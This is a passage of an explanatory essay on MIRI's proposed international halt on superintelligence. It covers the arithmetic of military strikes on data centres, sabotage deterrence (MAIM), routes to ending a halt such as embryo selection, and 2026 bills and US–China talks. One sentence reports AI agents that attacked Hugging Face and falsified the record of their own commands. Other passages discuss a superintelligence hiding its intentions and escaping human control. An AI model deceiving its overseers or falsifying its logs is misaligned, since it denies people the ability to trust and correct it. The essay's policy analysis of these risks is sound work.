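That is 38% of the deaths in the war, so the strike is worth it if it raises the chance of war by less than 38 percentage points. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% gets:

0.5 × 0.10 × 0.5 × 8 billion = 200 million lives

Now the strike is worth it only if it adds less than 4 points. The table repeats the calculation for a facility with only a 5% chance of building superintelligence.

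| Chance the facility builds superintelligence | Acceptable added risk of war if superintelligence is 95% likely to kill everyone | Acceptable added risk if it is 10% likely to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 38 points | 4 points |
| 5% | 3.8 points | 0.4 points |

With these numbers, doubt about whether the facility would build superintelligence matters about as much as doubt about whether superintelligence would be catastrophic. Even someone convinced that it would be catastrophic shouldn't accept a 10-percentage-point increase in the risk of nuclear war to destroy a data centre that probably wouldn't have built it.

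That is awkward for a treaty with a training limit that dozens of harmless models had already passed. One illegal run just above the limit would almost certainly not produce superintelligence. The better argument for attacking is that if one country broke the halt and got away with it, others would follow until one of them built superintelligence. Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about North Korea, saying nobody should let it "shatter a setup that protects all life on Earth". But states would have to make a political judgement about how likely a single violation was to end the halt, because spies can't observe that directly.

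Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and point out that governments take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. This argument is stronger for a treaty than for an airstrike, because a treaty costs money and slows research, while an attack on a major nuclear power could itself kill billions.

The result is different for a country with few nuclear weapons, such as North Korea, which Yudkowsky estimates has around 50 bombs. If North Korea's retaliation would kill 20 million people and nobody else would join the war, the person with the 10% estimate should support bombing the more promising facility even if retaliation were certain, because the strike would save 200 million lives on average.

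The acceptable risk of war also depends on whether we count only people alive today. Some people would probably survive a nuclear war and have descendants, but extinction would prevent all future generations. Anyone who cares a great deal about them would therefore accept a much higher risk of war than the table suggests.

### What past strikes achieved

Governments have attacked nuclear programmes several times, with mixed results. Yudkowsky's favourite example is Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor that Israel bombed in 1981. He argues that without the attack, Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait. But after the bombing, Iraq began a larger, secret effort to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Historians still disagree about whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Iraq try harder to get one.

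Israel's bombing of a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007 had a clearer result. Syria didn't strike back, and it isn't known to have rebuilt the site.

Scher and colleagues cite three other precedents. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. In 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in Operation Desert Fox, after Iraq obstructed weapons inspections. The inspectors left before the bombing and didn't return for four years. In June 2025 Israel bombed many of Iran's nuclear facilities, and American aircraft joined in nine days later. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar. It then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer account for Iran's most highly enriched uranium.

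These attacks did not set off a nuclear war, but none of the targets had nuclear weapons. Most of the attacks delayed the programs they targeted. Two also led to the loss of international inspections, which would be a serious problem for a halt that depends on knowing where the chips are. Enforcing a halt for decades might require several such attacks on the same country.

An attack on a data centre might cause a longer delay than one on centrifuges. Iran could build replacement centrifuges itself, but very few countries can make advanced AI chips, and the treaty would stop members from selling them. However, a finished model is a file, and if the developers had already copied it elsewhere, destroying the building would achieve very little.

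### The countries nobody could bomb

VICE argued that if the United States or China bombed a data centre in the other country, the attack would start a war, "full stop". It pointed out that the Pentagon had just shot down a Chinese balloon over the United States, and argued that the country would therefore be very unlikely to ignore an airstrike on San Antonio.

This objection seems right about the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. They have most of the world's frontier AI developers, and each could destroy much of the other. They could use force together against a third country, but the halt between them would have to depend on inspections and on each believing it was better off without superintelligence. Whether they could reach such an agreement is a separate question. If they did, and both were frightened of superintelligence, Yudkowsky's plan would make more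 sense, because few countries could defy them both.

Russia would still be a problem. Yudkowsky says the allies should be ready to attack a Russian data centre even if they were certain Russia would respond with nuclear weapons. By the calculation above, that is hard to justify even if superintelligence would almost certainly cause extinction. The allies would also have to be confident that the facility would build superintelligence and that bombing it would prevent extinction, or else give great weight to future generations. If Russia's leaders did the same calculation, they might not believe the threat.

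### Bad intelligence and weak law

An attack can also be based on a mistake. In 2003 the American government was confident that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but it found no stockpiles after invading. A suspicious data centre could be even harder to judge. Chips that train a forbidden model look the same from outside as chips that run a permitted one, and a government that refused inspectors might only be protecting military secrets. If a country openly broke the halt, other governments might have only months to decide whether to attack.

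The draft treaty's safeguards don't help much when enforcement means bombing, because a review afterward can't undo the destruction or deaths. The treaty also presumes that any illegal training run aims at superintelligence. That presumption makes it easier for a prosecutor to impose a fine, but it is a dangerous basis for deciding whether to go to war.

The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft relies on Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which protects a country's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack. Scher and colleagues argue that the threat could develop so fast that countries would have to defend themselves before an attack. A commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a copy of the TIME essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, knew of no treaty that allowed force against a country outside it unless that country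 had attacked first. The commenter thought Israel was right to bomb Osirak but said the bombing was illegal and so couldn't serve as a legal precedent. The Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn it.

Yudkowsky accepts that attacking a non-signatory would be "extraordinary". The one clearly legal route is for the UN Security Council to authorise force against a threat to peace. The Council could do this against North Korea if none of its five permanent members vetoed it, but Russia, as a permanent member, could veto the use of force against itself.

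### Sabotage without a treaty

Governments might attack each other's AI projects even without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describe what they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war because both would lose it.

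Under MAIM, a country that tried to dominate the world with AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, probably by cyberattack at first. A data centre is a large and fragile target, so rivals would have a good chance of succeeding. If every major power knows this, none tries to dominate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, and are not calling for attacks.

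Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) partly answers the objection that nuclear powers can't coerce each other. A cyberattack that ruins a training run is much less likely than an airstrike to start a war, and the victim may not know who did it. MAIM also doesn't require American and Chinese leaders to believe that AI could cause human extinction, only to fear each other's power, which they already do.

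*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence is unlikely to stay stable. It works only if the important people already believe in it, and there may always be someone "who doesn't get the word". Chips and training methods also keep improving, so deterrence would probably be temporary. It might make AI more dangerous, because each country would want systems that strongly favoured its own side while policing its rivals, which could encourage those systems to seek power. The paper adds that doing nothing isn't safe either, because racing without deterrence also raises the risk of escalation.

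Two months after the MAIM paper came out, MIRI's Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher considered a similar future, which they called "Threat of Sabotage", in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). They concluded that it carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, as did every other path they examined except a halt. This is a reasonable conclusion if alignment needs decades. Sabotage can delay a project for months or years, but both countries keep their laboratories and continue to improve their methods. They also have no agreed limit, so neither knows exactly which project would provoke an attack.

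Enforcement under MIRI's treaty would use many of the same weapons as MAIM, but the limit would be public and inspectors would check compliance. That should make accidental conflict less likely. But if governments won't sign the treaty, mutual sabotage may be the only enforcement available.

### Should advocates say it aloud?

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who founded the security consultancy Gladstone AI, wrote the first assessment of catastrophic AI risk that the American government commissioned. They want the United States to prepare ways to enforce a future deal with China. When Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, asked whether someone should get bombs ready in case data centres went rogue, Jeremie Harris said that this was where he disagreed with Yudkowsky, and that "certain things don't have to be said."

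He has a point about persuasion. The TIME essay made several arguments for a moratorium, but VICE's readers came away with a story about nuclear war. People who might have supported a treaty had an easy reason to dismiss it, and opponents of regulation still use the passage on military force. Yudkowsky complains that they misquote him as wanting to "bomb datacenters", which makes a government's last resort sound like a terrorist attack by an individual. Yudkowsky had one day to write the essay and thought he had phrased that passage carefully.

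His argument for plain speaking is about what governments should tell each other. North Korea's leaders would need to know what would happen to their data centre, and diplomats could tell them privately once there was a treaty. Readers of a magazine in 2023 didn't need that warning, because there was no treaty and nobody to threaten.

But Yudkowsky says that if he had left enforcement out, the same critics would have called him naive for not realising that somebody might have to enforce his treaty. A legislature would ask about enforcement before ratifying the treaty, and supporters who had signed up for a peaceful ban might then feel he had misled them.

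## How would the halt end?

Yudkowsky and Soares don't want a halt to last forever, and they don't think it could. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they predict that researchers would eventually find much cheaper ways to build AI, or that someone would get around the ban. They guess that keeping humanity where it is now forever would take "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities". They therefore see the halt as a way to gain time, and they need a plan for using it. MIRI has suggested that governments could lift the ban once alignment research had matured, or that biotechnology could produce people clever enough to solve the problem.

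### The conditions for restarting

Scher and colleagues want their treaty to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They leave the details open but suggest that governments might require:

- a strong alignment research field that has been solving alignment problems successfully for years;
- established agreement that the methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI;
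- a globally monitored project that develops AI with due caution.

Governments could add other requirements, such as a way to deal with mass unemployment or to stop a few people from using AI to seize power.

Inspectors could check whether the controls and the joint project exist, but the list includes no test for whether a method would work on a superintelligence. The American and Chinese governments would have to make that scientific judgement, and each would have a veto on the treaty's council. Other countries could recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years, but the council could ignore them.

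The restart conditions don't appear in the treaty's articles on revision and duration. Two governments could therefore lift the ban before the conditions were met, and a single government could keep it in place long afterwards. Each new council member would also get a veto, so the halt would become harder to end as the council grew. Scher and colleagues see this difficulty as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits.

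A scientific disagreement could also lead to military conflict. Suppose American experts became convinced that alignment was solved and Chinese experts did not. If the United States then left the treaty and resumed frontier AI development alone, China could treat the American project as grounds for an attack.

MIRI itself wrote in its strategy update that regulators "may have a difficult time determining" when it was safe to go ahead. In a briefing on extinction risk, MIRI (2024) also doubted that a well-funded crash programme could correctly identify solutions "that won't kill us". If experts can't recognise a correct solution, their agreement is poor evidence that they have one. A long halt would give them more time to check, but it's unclear what they would learn to become better judges.

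### A record of success on weak models

During the halt, researchers could study existing models and train new ones below the compute cap. Over twenty years, they might stop these models from lying and cheating and build an excellent safety record. But if humanity gets only one try at superintelligence, that record would be poor evidence that superintelligence would be safe, because it would come entirely from AI too weak to take over.

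A good theory of how training produces goals might help end the halt. Einstein worked out general relativity from slight evidence, and it correctly predicted how clocks on satellites would behave decades before there were any satellites. If researchers had a similarly good theory of training, they could confirm its predictions on weak models and have some reason to trust it on stronger ones. Nobody has such a theory yet.

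Alternatively, the joint project could train slightly stronger models one at a time and study each before going further. That would supply the missing evidence, but it closely resembles Plan A, which Soares doubts would work. It would also take the risk the halt was meant to avoid, although with better monitoring and less pressure to hurry.

The alignment research needed to end the halt safely could also make it harder to enforce. Yudkowsky and Soares say on the *If Anyone Builds It* website that people who studied today's language models would probably learn enough to build much more efficient AI long before they learned enough to align it.

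### Why enhance people?

Yudkowsky and Soares would rather make people smarter first and then have those people work on alignment. Their *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, compares today's researchers to alchemists, who sincerely thought they were learning to turn lead into gold. Humanity could survive the alchemists' mistakes but might not survive a similar one about superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people "one or two steps beyond" Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice when they were fooling themselves and expect an idea to work only when it would.

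They also think enhanced people would be much safer than AI because humans come "pre-aligned", with roughly the same brains and emotions as everyone else. According to MIRI's strategy update, success would also be easier to judge, because officials who can't tell whether a superintelligence is safe might still be able to tell whether a person has become a better scientist.

*HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), an essay on human intelligence amplification, argues that making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk of extinction, because making them less intelligent wouldn't, and it would be a strange coincidence if today's level were the safest. For AI, it is doubtful that lower intelligence wouldn't reduce the risk. Less intelligent people might never have invented AI, and more intelligent people could speed up capabilities as well as alignment. The argument is stronger during a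 halt, when people couldn't legally work on capabilities.

Yudkowsky and Soares say it is very uncertain whether enhancing human intelligence would work. They recommend exploring other options too, and ask people who dislike the enhancement idea to support the halt anyway.

### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection is the only route people can already use. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic fertilises several eggs in a laboratory. It can then take a few cells from each embryo and calculate a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. The parents choose the embryo with the highest score.

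The average gain over picking an embryo at random is roughly:

expected maximum of n standard normal draws × r × 15/√2

Here n is the number of embryos and r is the correlation between the score and IQ. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, and dividing by √2 accounts for the fact that siblings vary genetically only about half as much as unrelated people. With ten embryos, the expected maximum is about 1.54. If the correlation is 0.4, the gain is:

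1.54 × 0.4 × 10.6 ≈ 6.5 IQ points

| Correlation between score and IQ | Best of 2 | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| 0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| 0.57 | 3.4 | 7.0 | 9.3 | 15.2 |
| √0.5 (about 0.71) | 4.2 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

Better scores help much more than extra embryos. Going from 10 embryos to 100 raises the gain by only about 63%, while doubling the correlation between the score and the trait doubles the gain.

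The bottom row matches the estimate in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) that choosing the best of ten embryos would add 11.5 points. That gain would require a score that explained half of the variation in IQ, far better than anything available then. Even so, they expected selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an analysis based on data from 2016–17, put the upper limit for the best of ten at 9 points if common genetic variants explain a third of the variation, which is close to the 0.57 row.

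In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that the scores available at the time could yield a gain of about 2.5 points. The formula gives the same result for five embryos and a correlation of 0.2. The researchers also looked at large families with adult children and found that the child with the best score for height usually wasn't the tallest. Parents who choose an embryo for intelligence could be similarly disappointed.

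The formula probably overstates how well the method works. Scores tend to predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers, because they partly reflect family background. Many couples also have fewer than ten usable embryos, and some embryos don't survive after implantation. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, described the approach as experimental, with most of the data coming from models rather than from the resulting children.

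Still, a small rise in average IQ can greatly increase the number of people with very high IQs. About 1,350 in a million people have an IQ above 145. Among a million children, an average gain of 3.3 points would roughly double that number, and a gain of 11.5 points would raise it to about 12,800. That would mean many more very able scientists, but it wouldn't produce anyone two steps beyond Einstein.

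*Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* (Ishii, 2026) notes that clinics already offer to help parents pick "intelligent" embryos, despite substantial uncertainty about whether this works. Ishii thinks policymakers should consider prohibiting polygenic selection, though they might eventually allow it for serious diseases that appear late in life. According to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a 2026 review, polygenic embryo screening isn't part of standard care, and professional societies have warned that it isn't ready.

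### Routes that might do more

Selection would be far more powerful if scientists could repeat it in the laboratory. They would take stem cells from the best embryo, turn them into eggs or sperm, make new embryos from those, and select again. This would fit several generations of selection into a few years. Shulman and Bostrom thought eggs and sperm made from stem cells could enable "very large changes". Researchers have bred mice from such cells, but no human birth from them is known.

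Embryo editing would change genes directly, and the gains from many edits could add up. *Embryo editing* uses results from 2015 in which the strongest variant was associated with about half an IQ point. At that rate, a gain of 15 points would take about 30 edits, but most variants have smaller effects. A variant that predicts intelligence may also have no effect itself and only sit near one that does. Each additional edit also adds to the risk of damaging the embryo's DNA. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a court later sent him to prison. No child is known to have been born from an embryo edited for intelligence.

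Editing adults' genes would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Denecke and Korpan argue that this might be possible, in a piece on the reading list in If Anyone Builds It's *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*. But doctors would have to get editing tools safely into a large share of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons, and many of the genes involved may have most of their effect before adulthood. The first gene-editing treatment regulators approved, in 2023, changes blood cells outside the body, which is much easier.

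Brain-computer interfaces are further along as medical devices, but not as a way to make people smarter. Implants have let paralysed people move a cursor by thinking, which restores a lost ability. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* (If Anyone Builds It), Yudkowsky and Soares call trying to keep up with AI this way "doomed". They also worry that if scientists began to work out how the brain stores information, AI researchers might be able to use the partial results first.

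MIRI's strategy update mentions one more option, uploading, which means copying a human brain into a computer. MIRI's draft treaty might forbid this, because it defines AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, and an uploaded person would seem to qualify.

### How long would it take?

If a halt began in 2027 and parents started selecting embryos immediately, the first children would be born in 2028 and might be ready to do research at 25, in 2053. Yudkowsky and Soares say enhanced researchers might then need "a significant number of years or decades". If they needed twenty years, the halt would have to last until 2073.

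The table compares this with two less mature routes. The development times are guesses, and the last column uses the earlier example of an agreement with a 5% chance of collapsing each year.

| Route | Years to develop | Research begins | Research ends | Chance the agreement lasts that long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embryo selection | 0 | 2053 | 2073 | 9% |
| Repeated selection or embryo editing | 15 | 2068 | 2088 | 4% |
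| Editing adults | 20 | 2047 | 2067 | 13% |

A commenter under MIRI's update objected that serious enhancement was many decades away, while extremely dangerous AI was probably a few years away. Yudkowsky and Soares would agree, which is why they say enhancement can't replace a halt. It is less clear that the halt could last long enough. Even if the research ban slowed progress in training methods to 20% a year, sixteen unmonitored chips could match today's 10²⁴ FLOP models with a week of training by about 2052, when the first selected children would be starting their careers.

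Gene editing in adults looks better on this measure because it doesn't require waiting for children to grow up, but it has the least evidence of any route that it would work at all.

### Smarter people might not be wiser

Greater intelligence doesn't guarantee good judgement in people, and Yudkowsky long ago gave up the idea that it would make AI more moral. Yudkowsky and Soares use von Neumann and Einstein as benchmarks, but von Neumann favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and Einstein spent about thirty years on a unified theory of physics that never worked.

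Yudkowsky and Soares answer that they would choose visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly, and put them in a well-designed institution. They accept that fear of a power grab is reasonable. This plan suits adults much better than embryos, because nobody can tell which embryo will be altruistic. Children born from selected embryos might also have no interest in alignment. Ishii lists a child's autonomy among the reasons parents may not get what they hoped for, and a government that wants researchers may not get them for the same reason.

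A commenter on *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* suggests that increasing a mind's intelligence without changing its values, which is part of what makes alignment hard, could be hard in humans too. The worry seems weak for a gain of ten IQ points, because people already differ by far more than that and mostly share the same basic motives. But the plan needs people far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived, and for them the worry is more serious.

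Embryo selection also raises questions of fairness. As *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* explains, polygenic scores work best for people who resemble the participants in the studies behind them, so they would help some populations more than others. Rich parents could also afford more rounds of IVF. A commercial market in embryo selection might make society much less equal, though a few thousand volunteers working on alignment would not.

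### A halt that nobody can end

If neither exit works, the halt could become permanent, and humanity would lose whatever good a safe superintelligence could have done. Some past technology bans were soon lifted, while others lasted longer than planned. Biologists lifted their 1974 moratorium on certain DNA experiments within about a year, once they had agreed on safety rules. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Germany shut down its oldest nuclear reactors for what was supposed to be three months. They never restarted, and in 2023 Germany closed its last nuclear plants.

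An AI halt looks more like the German case. The biologists could agree on how to contain a microbe in a laboratory, but a superintelligence might hide its intentions, and nobody knows how to prove that it isn't hiding them. A government that required such proof before lifting the halt might never lift it.

Some supporters would welcome a very long or permanent halt. One commenter on MIRI's update wanted superintelligence to come somewhere between a century from now and never, and another wanted humanity to accept its limits and "rationally stagnate our technology". A few forum comments don't show how common these views are. But a campaign that recruits everyone who dislikes AI will include people who would oppose a restart even if alignment had been solved, and governments would have to listen to them.

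Enhancement by embryo editing has an extra obstacle, because many countries already ban implanting edited embryos. Like the AI halt, these bans cover a dangerous technology and have no end date, and countries would have to lift them before embryo editing could help end the halt.

Smarter people might at least make a long halt easier to bear. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest on the If Anyone Builds It website that such people could design better treaties and speed up medicine and other sciences, so there would be less reason to want superintelligence quickly.

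A halt could also end without either exit. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project would build superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building it themselves. A government in that position might restart development because it feared a rival's secret project, even if no one had solved alignment.

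## Would governments agree to it?

No country with a leading AI company has proposed a halt. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty doesn't yet exist. Advocates reply that hostile governments have signed arms-control treaties before, and that this one could start with only two countries.

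### Why rivals might want the same thing

Countries compete for weapons because the owner gains an advantage. Andrea Miotti argues in the online magazine Persuasion that nobody would own a superintelligence the way a country owns a weapon, because it would pursue its own objectives whatever its makers wanted. If so, no country gains by building one. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, the British peer Lord Hunt argues that armed forces increasingly depend on AI, so the countries leading an arms race could lose control of their own military systems.

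This argument works only on leaders who think they would lose control. Suppose American leaders believe they have an 80% chance of beating China to superintelligence. They score winning at +100, losing at −100, a halt at 0, and a superintelligence that nobody controls at −1,000. If they saw no danger of losing control, racing would be worth:

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60

If they put the chance of losing control at p, it would be worth:

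60 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p

This is positive as long as p is below about 5.7%, so an official who puts the danger at 1% should race, while one who puts it at 10% should want the halt. China's leaders, with a 20% chance of winning, would score the race at −60 even with no danger, so they should prefer a halt however small they think the danger is.

The scores are invented and are based on the assumption that a halt would hold. But they suggest that the leading country is harder to persuade, and Trump says America leads "by a lot".

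American analysts disagree about whether China would really be keener. The National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish think tank, says Beijing strongly favours AI arms control, partly because it is behind and partly because it intends to cheat. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* describes China as sceptical of arms control in general, and expects it to be sceptical of any limit on its AI too.

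China's record on nuclear weapons fits the second account better. It has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia, yet it has repeatedly refused to join them in a new arms control agreement, according to The Star's *US unlikely to convince China to join new nuclear arms control agreement* (2026). But a country with a few hundred warheads can still deter one with thousands, whereas the country that came second in a race to superintelligence might have no way to deter the winner. Beijing could therefore refuse nuclear limits and still want limits on AI.

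### Where the nuclear comparison holds and where it breaks

Enemy governments have agreed to limit weapons before. In a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. Hunt points out that 98% of countries have ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. Miotti borrowed from that convention and from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty when he drafted his compute cap in 2023. Building a frontier model, like building a nuclear bomb, takes a large industrial effort that inspectors can look for.

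After Hiroshima, everyone knew what a nuclear weapon could do, so American and Soviet negotiators didn't have to argue about whether the danger was real. Governments considering a halt to AI have no comparable example, because nobody has built a superintelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares think building one would kill everyone.

Unlike frontier AI, nuclear warheads also earn no money. After meeting Xi Jinping in November, Trump told a Fox News reporter that he would accept reasonable AI rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). The Chemical Weapons Convention avoided this conflict by leaving the chemical industry in business. A halt would let companies keep selling today's AI but forbid the better models that many investors are paying for.

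The Non-Proliferation Treaty required less of the strongest countries than a halt would. It let the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons while other members promised not to build any, whereas a halt would have to bind the two countries leading in AI first.

Cheating matters more here too. If the Soviet Union had hidden twenty missiles in 1990, the United States could still have deterred it with thousands of its own. If a secret AI project succeeds, there may be no second chance. The worst precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union signed and then broke with an enormous secret programme. That convention had no inspections, while MIRI's proposed treaty would have many.

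The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* concludes that Washington should talk to Beijing but avoid binding commitments "at all costs". It praises the Cold War hotline because it helped in a crisis without limiting anyone. This view is reasonable for someone who sees AI mainly as a contest between countries, but it makes much less sense if the danger comes from the AI itself, because a hotline can't prevent a company from building an AI that nobody can switch off.

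The timing is also bad. The last American–Russian nuclear treaty expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries with no agreed limits for the first time in half a century, as a nuclear policy expert points out in Harvard Magazine's *Five Questions with Matthew Bunn*. If they can't renew a treaty they know how to verify, a far more demanding AI treaty that includes China looks unlikely soon.

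### The 2025 statement and the polls

In October 2025 a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable. A signatory writing for RUSI, a British defence think tank, says more than 800 prominent people joined, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The list also included political opponents such as Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice.

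Like MIRI's halt, the statement sets conditions instead of an end date. But it doesn't mention a compute cap, inspections or force, so the signatures aren't evidence of support for MIRI's treaty.

The institute also published a survey of 2,000 American adults, in which 64% wanted nobody to develop superhuman AI, either until someone had proved it safe and controllable or ever. That figure therefore includes people who would eventually accept superintelligence. The survey also doesn't show how many would keep their answer if it meant a treaty with China or slower medical progress. The institute campaigns for the policy it was asking about.

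Campaigners might also be tempted to cite a 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, working with the University of Chicago, which found 53% of Americans "extremely" or "very" concerned about AI's environmental impacts, up from 41% a year earlier. This figure does not measure concern about extinction. It may still matter politically, because Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that opposition to data centres has already brought Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders together.

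### A ban before Congress

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, have written a bill that would ban superintelligence in the United States. They unveiled it on September 23, when it still had no number. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gives September 3 as the date of introduction, but that day's release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, calls the bill "forthcoming".

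The bill has a permanent part and a temporary part:

| | Banned for good | Paused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What | Developing or deploying superintelligence | Developing advanced AI |
| Until | No end date or restart conditions | A new federal agency is running and has set rules for safe development |
| Afterwards | The agency supervises the destruction of any superintelligence | Companies submit plans before development and need approval before public release |

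Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. That covers human-level AI, so the ban is wider than its name suggests. The definition also includes any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A person who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means losing its legal right to exist.

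According to Roll Call, Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans or modify their own functions. Read strictly, the ban might cover models already in use, since some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified the record of their own commands. The summary leaves room for a milder approach, in which the agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities.

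The permanent ban goes further than MIRI would, since MIRI wants humanity to build superintelligence eventually. The pause is much weaker, because it could end as soon as a regulator had written its rules, whether or not anyone had solved alignment. The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but the domestic pause would take effect without them. Casar says some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

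Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". But the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants Trump and Xi to make an enforceable deal, praised the bill's sponsors without endorsing the ban.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, says the bill faces long odds in the current Republican-controlled Congress, which has struggled to pass much milder rules. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In late November, Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari wrote that a pause and a ban couldn't wait until then.

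### Britain, and a principle everyone can sign

On September 8 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a similar bill in the British Parliament, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which ControlAI drafted. It would ban superintelligence, monitor the work that leads to it, and require the government to seek a global ban. The bill defines superintelligence as AI able to seriously damage national security by getting around or neutralising human authorities.

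Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers wouldn't support the proposed ban but were considering narrower measures.

The British government has since become more worried. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI which builds better AI without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants the group's members to sign a "Manchester Compact" that November.

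10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims for the compact: AI that does what people want and that they can correct, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and benefits for the public without misuse. None of these is a halt, but a G20 agreement would include both America and China, and independent checks would at least let outsiders into the laboratories.

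Other governments have taken similar positions. In September, twenty-two countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" the next day. At a summit in Barbados in late November, he asked countries to begin discussing a shared framework for managing AI risk, but said the aim was "not to stop innovation" (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*).

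The principle of human control is easy to support because it leaves open what to do if control proves impossible. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, the principle implies a ban, but none of these governments has drawn that conclusion.

The UN's work on autonomous weapons suggests that such talks move slowly. Its members have discussed these weapons since 2013. In *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, an interview available by early December 2026, Goldberg describes a recent setback in efforts to negotiate a binding treaty. The Global South and the countries that lead in AI still disagree about what makes AI dangerous. MIRI's plan tries to avoid this problem by starting with the two countries whose agreement matters most.

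### First steps between Washington and Beijing

Under MIRI's staged approach, America and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. Countries would start with transparency and confidence-building measures and accept stricter limits later. At each step, America and China could each see whether the other keeps its word before risking more. But companies would keep building better models and adding chips in the meantime.

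The two countries may have begun something like the first stage. They held one round of government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, then largely dropped the subject from their public agenda for two years. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* credits its return largely to Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed governments in the spring of 2026.

At a summit in Washington in September, Trump and Xi agreed to regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The talks concern AI in general, not a ban on superintelligence. The White House calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump now uses "super intelligence", or SI, for all AI. China's version of the announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

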